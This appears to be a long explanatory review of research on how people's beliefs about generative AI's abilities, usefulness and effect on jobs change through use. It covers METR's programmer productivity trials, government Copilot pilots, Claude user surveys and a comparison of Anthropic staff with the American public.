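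Sixteen rounds of trivia is not much experience, but He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) found no sign that people with more experience of generative AI predict its choices more accurately. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, participants made a series of economic decisions about things like risk, waiting and sharing, and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. On average, they expected it to choose much as humans do, which it didn't. Each person's predictions also leaned towards their own choices.

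The study is about what AI chooses rather than what it can do, and the researchers did not randomly assign people's experience with AI. Few people have watched a chatbot divide a sum of money, so years of ordinary use may have offered no relevant lessons.

### A null result on easy mistakes

If people judge AI as they would a student, they should pay less for a tool that fails at easy tasks than for one that fails at hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), with 577 American adults and a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use it on new tasks, where each success would earn them 50 cents.

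Bids fell as the number of errors rose, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks made no clear difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy-task errors and 25 after hard-task errors, a gap that chance could easily produce.

This is weaker evidence against human projection than it may seem. The researchers planned the study to detect differences of about five cents, so they could have missed a smaller effect. Bids fell by only slightly more than that between one error and five. Participants also answered general questions about AI before and after the experiment, such as whether it made them more productive. Those who had seen errors on easy tasks became somewhat less positive about AI than those who had seen errors on hard tasks, a statistically significant difference.

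The design may also have made the tool unusually easy to understand. Participants saw ten results, arranged from simplest to most complex or the reverse, followed by a summary. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's response to a jagged frontier depends on whether it matches what they expected and how clearly they can see it. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people know what it can do and rely on it without worry. On this account, Dreyfuss and Raux's participants fell back on what humans find difficult because they could learn so little from one result, while people who can see the pattern don't need to.

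Bids were also only 6 cents lower after the tool made five errors in ten than after it made one. Someone who cared only about the expected payoff, and who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate just shown, would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. People undervalued the tool most when it had done best. However, they had to write the instructions themselves, so some may have doubted their own skill rather than the tool's.

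### Turning against algorithms

In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", the tendency of people to turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it makes fewer mistakes than a human. Suppose a forecasting program is wrong two times in ten and a human forecaster three times in ten. Someone who switches to the human after the program's first error will, on average, get more wrong forecasts.

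Later research also found the opposite. Anthis and colleagues cite studies of "algorithm appreciation", in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's, and of automation bias, in which they favour automated advice even when they shouldn't. How people respond depends on factors such as whether the task seems objective, whether they can overrule the algorithm and whether they have been told it is a novice or an expert. Professionals, too, can rely on AI too little or too much. Qi and Wang cite one study in which retail managers ignored pricing advice that would have raised revenue, and another in which radiologists abandoned correct decisions because of wrong AI outputs.

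Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that human projection could explain some of this conflict. People would trust a machine too little after seeing it fail at a task they find easy, and too much after seeing it succeed at one they find hard. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it explains the older findings. Anthis and colleagues also point out that much of the earlier research used tools that offered simple recommendations. That research may not apply to systems that write whole documents or programs.

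Both habits can keep people from seeing more evidence of what AI can do. Someone who gives up on AI after a bad answer never sees the good answers that would have followed, and someone who accepts everything it produces never finds the errors. Qi and Wang cite De Véricourt and Gurkan, who found in a mathematical analysis that people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are. For instance, a loan officer who overrules an algorithm and refuses an applicant will never know whether that applicant would have repaid.

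### Whether people can tell how much AI helps them

Users might be expected to know at least what AI does for their own work. The best-known evidence that they don't is a 2025 experiment by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each. The measure was simple:

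Effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

With so few programmers in the study, the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. But even at 2%, the programmers would have overestimated AI's effect by 22 percentage points. Outside experts also overestimated it, with economists predicting that AI would cut the time by 39% and machine-learning specialists predicting 38%.

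These programmers could see whether their code worked, and they recorded how long each task took. But they did each task only once, so they didn't know how long it would have taken without AI. That may be why their forecast barely changed after months of experience.

The slowdown may no longer hold. The programmers mainly used models from early 2025 (Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet) on large projects they already knew extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalising to other settings or later models. In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with 57 programmers, including ten from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect.

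METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably also discouraged people from taking part. METR now thinks it likely that AI speeds these programmers up more than it did in early 2025, but can't tell from its data by how much.

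The follow-up also doesn't settle whether programmers have become better judges of their own gain. One analysis of its data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), suggests that their forecasts contain some information. It estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across all tasks. The programmers who held back tasks also made it harder for themselves to judge their gain, because someone who always uses AI for the jobs where it seems most helpful never finds out how those jobs would have gone without it.

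Technical workers' estimates of how much AI helps them have kept rising. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 of them about AI's effect on their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median answers to three questions about the value of the work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. The gain in speed can exceed the gain in value because AI makes minor jobs quick enough to be worth doing. A researcher who uses AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour may count the week it would have taken by hand as time saved, even though nobody would have spent a week on it.

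METR's survey had no measured gains to compare with these answers, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Researchers looked into seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. They could inspect public work from two of them and were confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff corrected their estimates because they knew about the earlier experiment, but it also considers that they may have corrected too far or that AI may help less with their kind of work.

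People also misjudge how well they have done with AI's help. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave people logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. ChatGPT raised participants' scores but also left them overconfident. Those using AI typically thought they had answered about 17 of 20 questions correctly when they had answered closer to 13, according to *The ChatGPT confidence gap*, an article on the programming site Hackr. They overestimated even though the researchers had promised extra money for accurate estimates, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

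The weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most on this kind of task. When people used ChatGPT, they were about equally overconfident at every skill level, and those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. A likely explanation is that participants were judging ChatGPT's answers, which read equally fluently whether they are right or wrong.

Using AI doesn't always make people overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test of six questions. On average, all five groups, including one that had no AI, underestimated their scores by half a question to one question. One group received feedback meant to help them monitor their own thinking, but the differences in prediction accuracy between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

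The most encouraging result comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). In this experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half the labs, chosen at random, allowed AI. All the students then took a test without AI, and another a week later. Those with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test and 3.9 points higher on the second.

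At the end, Contractor and Reyes asked every student how much AI had changed their test scores, or would have changed them. Both groups thought AI helped. The average guess among students who had been free to use it was close to the measured effect, while the others guessed too high.

Access was assigned at random, so the difference in beliefs is unlikely to come from the kind of student who chooses AI. However, the groups answered slightly different questions, one about something that had happened and the other about something imaginary. A group's average answer can also be accurate when many of its members are wrong, as with the maths questions. Even so, this is good evidence that hands-on use can improve people's judgement of AI. The students without access had probably used chatbots before too, without learning the same thing from ordinary use.

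### When experience teaches correctly

The students had an advantage over the people answering law school questions because they studied with AI and then took a test without it, which gave them a sense of how much they had learned. Someone who reasons through a problem with ChatGPT and never tries a similar one alone has little basis for telling their own understanding apart from a convincing answer.

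Quick, clear feedback helps people learn only about what it measures. A programmer who runs a test learns within seconds whether the code works, which teaches them a lot about what AI can do but not how much time it saves. To measure the time saved, the programmer would have to do some randomly chosen tasks without AI and compare the times. METR found that many programmers would not do this even when paid $50 an hour.

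Feedback may also work better when people see many results together. Kelly and colleagues' participants learned each score separately and settled on the wrong estimates, while people who watched the diagram tool saw an orderly set of successes and failures and then a summary. No experiment has compared these two kinds of feedback directly, so the tasks themselves may explain the difference. Anyone can try the second kind by predicting how an AI system will do on each of twenty tasks with known answers, some easy and some hard, and then looking at all the results at once. The test needs repeating whenever a much better model comes out.

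If Dreyfuss and Raux are right, a chatbot with a name and a friendly manner encourages people to reason about it as they would about a person, and a plainer one would leave them more open to judging it by what it does. Dreyfuss and Raux also cite research showing that people trust human-like machines more, so companies have little reason to make their products plainer.

These conditions are rare in everyday use. People most often use AI to look something up, usually because they don't already know the answer. Unless they check the answer elsewhere, they learn only whether it sounded right.

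## How workers' beliefs change when AI enters their work

When AI enters a workplace, workers may change their minds about what it can do, how useful it is in their own job, and how secure that job is. These beliefs can change independently. For example, a clerk who issues road permits might think more highly of AI in general after an assistant summarises long email threads surprisingly well, but still find it less useful than hoped if office rules forbid using it on permit applications. If the department stops replacing people who leave, the clerk may also feel less secure, regardless of what the assistant can do.

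Most workplace studies measure how useful workers find AI. Few measure what workers think AI can do, and even fewer compare those beliefs with AI's actual performance. METR's trial of programmers made that comparison for time saved.

### Before and after a pilot

One of the few studies to question the same workers twice took place at North Carolina's Department of Transportation, which gave about 175 employees the office version of Microsoft's Copilot for an eight-week pilot in 2025. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) compares employees' answers before they had any training or access with their answers in the final week. The comparison covers the 124 people who gave usable answers both times. Most of the group had little or no earlier experience with Copilot.

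| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 3.62 |
| Ease of use (1 to 5) | 3.60 | 3.69 |
| Intention to use it (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.88 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.20 | 3.24 |
| Expected to use it, then used it, for data and charts | 73% | 43% |
| The same for presentations | 62% | 34% |
| The same for summaries | 89% | 92% |
| Worried about accuracy | 74% | 44% |
| Worried about privacy or data | 56% | 23% |
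| Worried about jobs or skills | 18% | 44% |

The percentages combine people whose overall view of Copilot held steady or improved with people whose view worsened, two groups that Shoghli and colleagues reported separately.

Of the four ratings at the top, only usefulness changed by more than chance could easily explain. Its drop of 0.23 is equivalent to about a quarter of the employees lowering every usefulness answer by one point while the rest kept theirs the same. Employees also became choosier about what they used Copilot for. Nearly everyone who had expected to use it for summaries did so, but many who had expected to use it for charts or presentations did not. Some may never have needed a chart in those eight weeks, but others had evidently tried, including one who wrote that "the functionality in Excel is lacking".

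Shoghli and colleagues interpret the lower usefulness rating as experience correcting inflated hopes. That is plausible, but nobody measured how well Copilot did these employees' work, so the study can't show that their beliefs became more accurate. Some may have concluded from one bad result that Copilot was no use for a whole type of task. The study also had no comparison group, and employees received training while they were using Copilot. Before getting access, they had to take a course that covered the department's rules on data, which may explain the drop in privacy worries better than eight weeks of using Copilot does.

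Individual employees' views changed more than the averages suggest. Shoghli and colleagues sorted employees into sceptics, enthusiasts and a cautiously positive middle group according to their first answers. By the end, 13 of the 19 enthusiasts had moved to a less favourable group, and 14 of the 35 sceptics had moved to a more favourable one. These shifts do not necessarily mean that using AI draws people towards a middle view.

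Some of this movement would have happened without any pilot, through regression to the mean. People's answers vary from day to day, so a group chosen for its very high scores will include some who happened to answer more warmly than usual. Their next answers will tend to be lower, just as the sceptics' will tend to be higher. These two movements should roughly cancel out, so they can't account for the fall in the overall average. Instead, the enthusiasts' usefulness rating fell from 4.75 to 3.95, while the sceptics' stayed at 3.05.

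Eight weeks may also be too short to see where opinions settle. At Fraunhofer, a large German research organisation, 550 employees received Copilot licences in May 2024. Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues surveyed them about six months later and again the following spring (*Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, 2026). On a scale from −3 to +3, scientists' average rating of Copilot's usefulness rose from 0.42 to 1.09. Administrative staff's average rose from 0.94 to 1.35, although chance could explain their increase.

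The two Fraunhofer surveys had 106 and 90 respondents, and most were different people. If disappointed users stopped responding, the average could have risen without anyone changing their mind. Copilot also received eight documented updates between November and April. If those updates improved it, the higher ratings were justified and suggest that regular users notice improvement. The German and American results are compatible if people are disappointed at first and then gradually find the tasks that suit the tool. Neither study followed the same workers long enough to show whether this happens.

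### Who changes their mind

In a smaller study, *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) had teams of undergraduate and graduate students write one-page research proposals on machine learning, some with AI and some without. Those who used AI expected to put considerable effort into refining its output (3.60 out of 5), but afterward rated the effort they had needed at 3.21. They also expected AI to speed up their work more than it did (3.53 before, 3.21 after). But their average rating of its helpfulness rose from 3.25 to 3.57, and their trust in its suggestions rose from 2.73 to 2.93.

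These students found that AI needed less correction than they had expected, but also saved less time than they had expected. The numbers are weak evidence, because the AI group had only 19 people and some people answered only one of the two questionnaires. In a group that small, one person changing an answer by one point moves an average by at least 0.05. The students' higher opinion of AI's helpfulness is also hard to check against their results. Human reviewers gave the AI-assisted proposals almost exactly the same scores as the others, but the two sets of teams mostly worked on different research questions.

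Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, followed 22 programmers at the software company SAP for four days. At the end, the researchers asked the programmers whether the study had affected how they viewed generative AI. Twelve said yes, nine said no and one gave a neutral answer. Those who said yes had used AI less before the study and rated themselves as less skilled with it, but they did not differ clearly from the rest in years of work experience.

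One of the twelve reported "a better understanding of its capabilities". Several of those who said no explained that they already used AI regularly and knew its strengths and weaknesses. This is consistent with people learning the most from their first few encounters with AI. However, the study taught the programmers unusually well, because it had them work through six kinds of task, including debugging, writing documentation and brainstorming, and some had never thought of using AI for several of these. A programmer using the same tool alone might have used it only to complete lines of code.

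The study also relied on the programmers' own accounts of whether they had changed their minds, which is weaker evidence than asking the same question before and after.

### Government trials with conflicting verdicts

In November 2023 the Australian government announced a six-month trial of Copilot, and it later distributed 5,765 licences across 56 agencies. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Employee-related outcomes*, 77% of the 330 people who completed surveys before and after using Copilot were optimistic about it, and opinion was slightly more positive afterwards. The agency concluded that the trial had largely met participants' high initial hopes. iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations* covered the same evaluation but reported that high expectations had largely gone unmet and that two-thirds of participants used Copilot a few times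 a week or less.

The two accounts may describe different beliefs. People can like a tool and want to keep it while finding fewer uses for it than they had hoped. The optimistic figure also comes from fewer than 6% of the licence holders, and people who had lost interest in Copilot were probably less likely to fill in a second survey. The evaluation could not track many beliefs over time because the Digital Transformation Agency repeated only three questions.

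Staff changed their minds much more in the Australian Treasury's own trial of Copilot. The Australian Treasury (2025) surveyed participants before and after the trial, which involved 218 staff over 14 weeks in mid-2024, according to IDM's *Treasury Copilot Trial Reveals Mixed Results*. Beforehand, 75% expected Copilot to help with some of their tasks and only 6% expected it to be of little or no use. Afterwards, 59% said they had little or no use for it, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft 365 Copilot trial isn't treasured by Australian government*.

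The gap between expectations and reality also reduced use of Copilot, according to a Treasury finding quoted by IDM. IDM reports that only about a quarter of participants were using Copilot frequently by the end. The participants may have been right about the 2024 version, though not necessarily about later ones.

### Large trials that left beliefs out

Several employers have randomly assigned which workers get access to AI. Such trials can show whether access changes workers' beliefs, but few of these employers have asked workers what they think AI can do.

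*Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. Staff volunteered either to answer questions about a long insurance document or to analyse insurance data, and the researchers then randomly chose who could use an AI tool built on GPT-4o. On the document task, people with AI scored 17% higher than those without it and took 34% less time. On the data task, they scored 12% lower and saved no time.

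The trial could have shown whether workers can tell when AI is helping them and when it is making their work worse. In a survey afterward, 66% of respondents who had used AI thought it was effective or very effective. But that figure combines the two tasks, so we don't know whether the people whose scores AI had lowered found it less effective than the others did. Only 51 of the 175 people the bank contacted replied, and the bank had not asked them the same question before the trial.

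One much larger trial is *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), the experiment by Dillon and colleagues that Henseke cites. It gave Copilot to a random half of 7,137 workers at many companies for six months. The researchers set out to measure how people's work changed, not what they believed about AI.

A few extra questions in a trial of that size could have taught us a lot. Suppose everyone had answered a question about whether they expected AI to eliminate their job, and 18% of the workers without Copilot had said yes. The trial would then have had a four in five chance of detecting a difference of about 2.5 percentage points between the two groups. If North Carolina had given Copilot to a random half of its 124 employees, it could have reliably detected only differences of about 19 points or more.

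Britain's Department for Work and Pensions compared Copilot users with non-users. On seven-point scales, users' job satisfaction was an estimated 0.56 points higher and their rating of the quality of their own work 0.49 points higher, according to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*. These ratings don't measure what workers thought AI could do. The department also couldn't establish that Copilot had caused the differences, because it had not allocated licences at random or surveyed staff beforehand.

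### What Claude users say about their own jobs

In its June 2026 Economic Index survey, Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, and what share it would be able to do in 12 months. Respondents chose from five bands, from almost none to nearly all. Close to six in ten picked a higher band for next year than for today, and over 35% expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

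People with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their work that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, the experienced group often mentioned judgement, knowledge of the situation, and building trust with other people. They may be right that senior work contains more of these things, but they may also be underrating AI, and Anthropic could not check this with the survey.

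People who handed whole tasks to Claude thought AI could do more of their job than did people who worked through tasks with it step by step. They may have learned this by delegating, but as in other surveys of users, they could also have believed it beforehand.

However, people in jobs where Claude already did a lot of the work expected about the same progress over the next year as people in jobs where it did little. For example, a software engineer and a construction manager would predict similar gains in their own fields. If people based their forecasts mainly on what they had seen at work, we might expect the engineer to predict more, since the engineer has probably watched AI improve much faster. The similarity suggests that many people's expectations come from something they share, such as the news.

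In the same survey, only 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job in the next year, but more than a third thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60% chance of losing theirs. The people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding new work. So among these respondents, those who believed AI could do more of their job also tended to feel better about that job.

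An earlier Anthropic study, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), points the other way. It analysed written interviews with 80,508 Claude users, about a fifth of whom voiced concern about AI displacing workers. Users were more likely to see a threat to their own job if people use Claude for a larger share of the tasks in their occupation. For every 10-percentage-point increase in that share, the proportion who saw a threat rose by 1.3 points, so it would be about 5 points higher in an occupation where people use Claude for 60% of tasks than in one where they use it for 20%.

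Worry also varied with how AI had changed the speed of people's work. Among people whose speed had stayed the same or improved, those who reported larger speedups were more likely to see AI as a threat to their job. An accountant who can now finish a two-hour task in 15 minutes, for example, might wonder how many accountants the firm will need. But the few people whom AI had slowed down were also more worried than those in the middle. Some were artists and writers who found AI too rigid to help with their own work but feared that its spread would leave less work for them.

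People with the largest speedups were more worried in one study, while people who delegated most were more optimistic in the other, and the reason for the difference is unclear. The two groups may overlap less than they seem to. Those who delegate whole tasks may include many people who run their own businesses and keep the time they save, whereas an employee who works faster may only be showing their employer that fewer staff could do the work. The method also matters, because the Economic Index survey asked directly about AI's effect on job security, while in the larger study Anthropic used Claude to infer people's worries, speedups and occupations from what they happened to mention.

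Surveys of one company's customers miss people who tried the product and gave up, whose opinion of AI is most likely to have fallen. The Economic Index survey also excluded anyone with fewer than five recent sessions. Around 30% of its respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. The larger study covered only personal accounts, so it left out people who use Claude solely through an employer. The surveys can suggest how beliefs differ among committed users, but not how common those beliefs are among workers or whether using Claude produced them.

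### AI that the employer chose

Almost all these studies looked at willing users. Fraunhofer's staff rated their use of Copilot as almost entirely voluntary, averaging 2.6 to 2.8 on a scale that ended at 3, and the Irish bank's staff volunteered for its experiment. Some people in Anthropic's larger study complained that their employers had imposed AI on them, but Anthropic did not report how many did or whether their beliefs differed from those of other participants. No study appears to have compared workers who chose AI with similar workers who had to use it.

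That comparison would be useful because requiring workers to use AI brings in people who would never have tried it, so the enthusiasm that leads others to start could not explain any change in their beliefs. However, reluctant users might do the minimum, such as pasting one email a week into a chatbot to satisfy a manager, and learn little from it.

An employer's choice of tool can also influence what workers believe about it before they have any evidence of their own. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) examines a company that gave its employees an AI assistant for questions about topics such as benefits and leave. Some employees trusted its answers without checking them because the company had approved it, while others were sceptical at first. Repeated use changed people's expectations only if the assistant behaved consistently, and they quickly stopped using it when its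 answers were wrong or irrelevant.

### Use, layoffs and the fear of losing one's job

American workers who use AI more are more afraid of losing their jobs. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis analyzed four national Gallup surveys from 2023 to early 2026. People who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear that their job would disappear within five years as those who used it only a few times a month or year. Makridis concludes that using AI raises anxiety, except among employees whose managers follow well-structured practices.

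*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), which surveyed public employees in several countries, found a different pattern. 75% of AI users were optimistic about AI in their field, compared with fewer than 40% of non-users, and non-users worried slightly more about job security. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other survey, which compared frequent users with occasional ones rather than users with non-users. Public employees may also have stronger protection against dismissal.

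Neither comparison shows that use changes how safe people feel, since people whose work AI does well have reason both to use it and to worry. But good management does not make AI less capable, so if it keeps well-managed workers from worrying, workers' fear must depend partly on what they expect their employer to do with AI.

Workers can also start to worry because AI has arrived at their workplace, whether or not they use it. Gallup found that 18% of all American employees thought AI or automation was likely to eliminate their job within five years, compared with 23% of those whose employer had adopted AI. The 18% includes this second group, so the gap between them and other employees must be larger than five points. These figures don't separate people who use AI from colleagues who only watch others use it.

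Layoffs and news reports could explain much of this fear. The share of workers who expect to lose their job to new technology rose from 15% in 2025 to 18% in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). AI use at work grew over roughly the same period, so the rise could reflect either that use or the layoffs and news reports. Half of employees in the 2025 survey thought losing their job this way was "not at all likely" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

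If using AI makes people afraid, fear should rise among new users and stay about the same among colleagues who don't use it. If layoffs and news make people afraid instead, both groups should become more worried at the same time, especially at companies that are cutting staff. To test this, researchers would need to follow users and non-users at the same companies through a round of layoffs, which no study appears to have done.

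Over eight weeks in North Carolina, worries about Copilot's accuracy fell, while worries about jobs, losing skills and relying on AI too much rose. Training and use are the more likely causes of the fall, since employees are unlikely to have learned from the news that Copilot was more accurate than they had feared. Anything that happened in those eight weeks could have caused the rise. In the Economic Index survey, only 38% of those who thought they were likely to lose their job gave AI as a reason, which suggests that much of the insecurity had other causes.

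Layoffs could also change what workers think AI can do. If an employer dismisses 50 people and attributes the layoffs to AI, the remaining staff may believe AI can do those jobs, even if the real reason was a fall in sales. They would then rate AI as more capable without having learned anything about it.

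## Whether people closest to AI see it differently

If working with capable AI teaches people what it can do, the staff of AI companies should have learned the most, because they use the strongest models all day, often on hard technical work. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher and colleagues compared the beliefs of Anthropic's staff with those of American adults. The two groups mostly agreed about what AI can do today but disagreed sharply about the next few years.

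### How the survey worked

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults between 11 and 23 August 2026. Anthropic asked its own staff largely the same questions that month, and 1,334 people from all departments answered. In *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the survey, Park (2026) describes several differences between the two polls.

Morning Consult's respondents had signed up to an online panel, so the survey missed adults who don't use the internet. The company weighted the answers to match the population by age, sex, race, education, region and income, but that can't correct for other differences, such as an unusual interest in technology. Anthropic did not weight its staff's answers.

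The adults could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. The researchers left these people out of each result, so the reported 39% of adults who expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 is 39% of those who gave an opinion. Counting everyone asked would lower the figure to between 31% and 34%. Staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question.

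The Nobel item came from a list of eight tasks that began with everyday emails. For each task, respondents said when AI would be able to do it as well as a skilled professional, regardless of whether any employer would use it.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present work by 2030 | 5% of workers | over half |
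| Average share of their working hours AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| Say a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

Answers in three of these four rows depend on what people do for a living. A roofer and a programmer could agree about AI and still give very different answers about their own work, because AI can't repair a roof. It would be fairer to compare Anthropic's programmers with programmers elsewhere. But the Nobel question is the same for everyone, and the gap there is 52 points, so different jobs can't be the whole explanation.

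In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that staff and the public probably don't hold different theories of the labour market, and that they differ in their experience of what AI can do. The data support the first claim better than the second, since the survey did not test where anyone's expectations came from.

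The researchers then put each person's answers into the model behind Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, which treats every job as a set of tasks that AI might speed up or take over. The median adult's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%. US growth is normally between 2% and 3%, so even the public's answers, taken literally, imply roughly double the usual rate. Only 3,259 adults, about six in ten of those asked about 2030, answered every question the model needed, and people with no firm opinion were probably the most likely to drop out.

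According to Park, beliefs about time savings contributed more than any other belief to the gap in implied growth. This calls for caution because people can misjudge how much time AI saves them. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Staff at Anthropic use much better models than those programmers had and may well save a great deal of time, but the survey recorded only their impressions.

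### What moved by September

Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions between 17 and 24 September. The median person's answers implied growth of 5.6%, almost the same as before. The largest shift was on the Nobel question, where the share expecting such a discovery to be possible by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%.

Chance alone would rarely produce a five-point change in samples this large. However, the largest change in any repeat survey is probably partly due to chance, and two samples from an online panel can differ in ways that weighting doesn't correct.

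If the change is real, hands-on use is unlikely to have caused it. The surveys were about a month apart, and AI use has been growing far too slowly to change many people's experience in that time. News about AI could reach far more people. People can apparently raise their expectations of AI without much new experience of it.

### What working at an AI company could teach

Anthropic's staff have seen AI agents do work that most Americans have not. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. The study also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they took up new AI tools. By contrast, very few American adults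 had ever used an agent.

Staff mostly rate today's AI as the public does, which is hard to explain if experience has taught them what it can do. The eight tasks may have been too broad to show a difference. The public's average could also be about right because some people overrate AI and others underrate it, just as people who misjudged ChatGPT on both easy and hard maths questions guessed its overall score almost exactly.

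Staff may instead have learned mainly how fast AI is improving. They see new models replace old ones, including models the public can't use yet. Someone who tries a chatbot once a year could form an accurate view of it each time and still have little sense of how fast AI is improving.

Claude users who don't work for Anthropic are a useful comparison because they still use the product heavily. In Anthropic's Economic Index survey, over 35% of them expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. The Decoder reports that 14% thought it could already handle between 60% and 90% of their tasks, and a few more thought it could do everything. These figures are much closer to the staff's expectations than to those of American workers, so people evidently don't need inside information or a job at Anthropic to expect a lot of AI.

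The same survey gives mixed support to the idea that watching AI work makes people expect faster progress. Users who delegated the most to Claude expected it to take on more of their tasks in the next year, but people in occupations that use Claude a lot made similar forecasts to people in occupations that use it little.

### What selection could explain

Someone who thinks AI is overrated has little reason to apply for a job at an AI company. So staff may have held high expectations before they arrived, and a short calculation shows how strong this selection would have to be to account for the whole gap on the Nobel question. Among staff, 91 people expect such a discovery to be possible for every 9 who don't. Among adults with an opinion, the numbers are 39 and 61. Dividing one ratio by the other gives:

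(91 ÷ 9) ÷ (39 ÷ 61) ≈ 16

For selection to explain the difference, people who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would have to be about 16 times as likely to end up at Anthropic as people who don't, assuming it recruited from the whole adult population. That seems unlikely, but Anthropic recruits from a narrower group. If 70% of the specialists it might hire already expected such a discovery, they would need to be only a little over four times as likely to join as the other specialists. That is quite plausible for a company founded on the idea that AI will soon be very powerful.

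Anthropic's hiring may strengthen the effect. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the company was asking job candidates a blunt question about money because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that people were joining for the wrong reasons. A firm that turns away applicants who mainly want to get rich will probably hire more people who think AI is important.

Once people have joined, they spend their days with colleagues who think the same way. This makes the 91% weaker evidence, because the 1,334 people share an office, a chat system and internal documents, so their judgements are not independent. They could all have picked up the same good evidence or the same mistake.

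Money could also influence their beliefs. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that by late October 2026 Anthropic had filed the document that American companies submit before selling shares to the public. Employees who hold shares stand to gain if investors expect AI to transform the economy. This could influence even employees who are sincere, since people find it easy to believe what would make them rich.

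The agreement about present abilities counts somewhat against both culture and money as explanations. One might expect staff who were merely enthusiastic, or were talking up the product, to exaggerate what it can do now as well. But both explanations remain possible, because a forecast for 2030 is easier to exaggerate than a claim anyone can check today.

Anthropic's *Economics* page lists a piece called *Working at the frontier shapes expectations for the future*. A single survey can't show that the work shaped staff's expectations, since they may have held them before joining. Anthropic could find out by surveying new recruits in their first week and again a year later. Comparing them with people who turned down a job offer would also help, since those people were presumably interested enough in AI to apply.

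### What outside experts and forecasters expect

People can know a lot about AI without working for a company that sells it. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys a group of experts, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. One of its surveys drew on 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks (LEAP, 2025).

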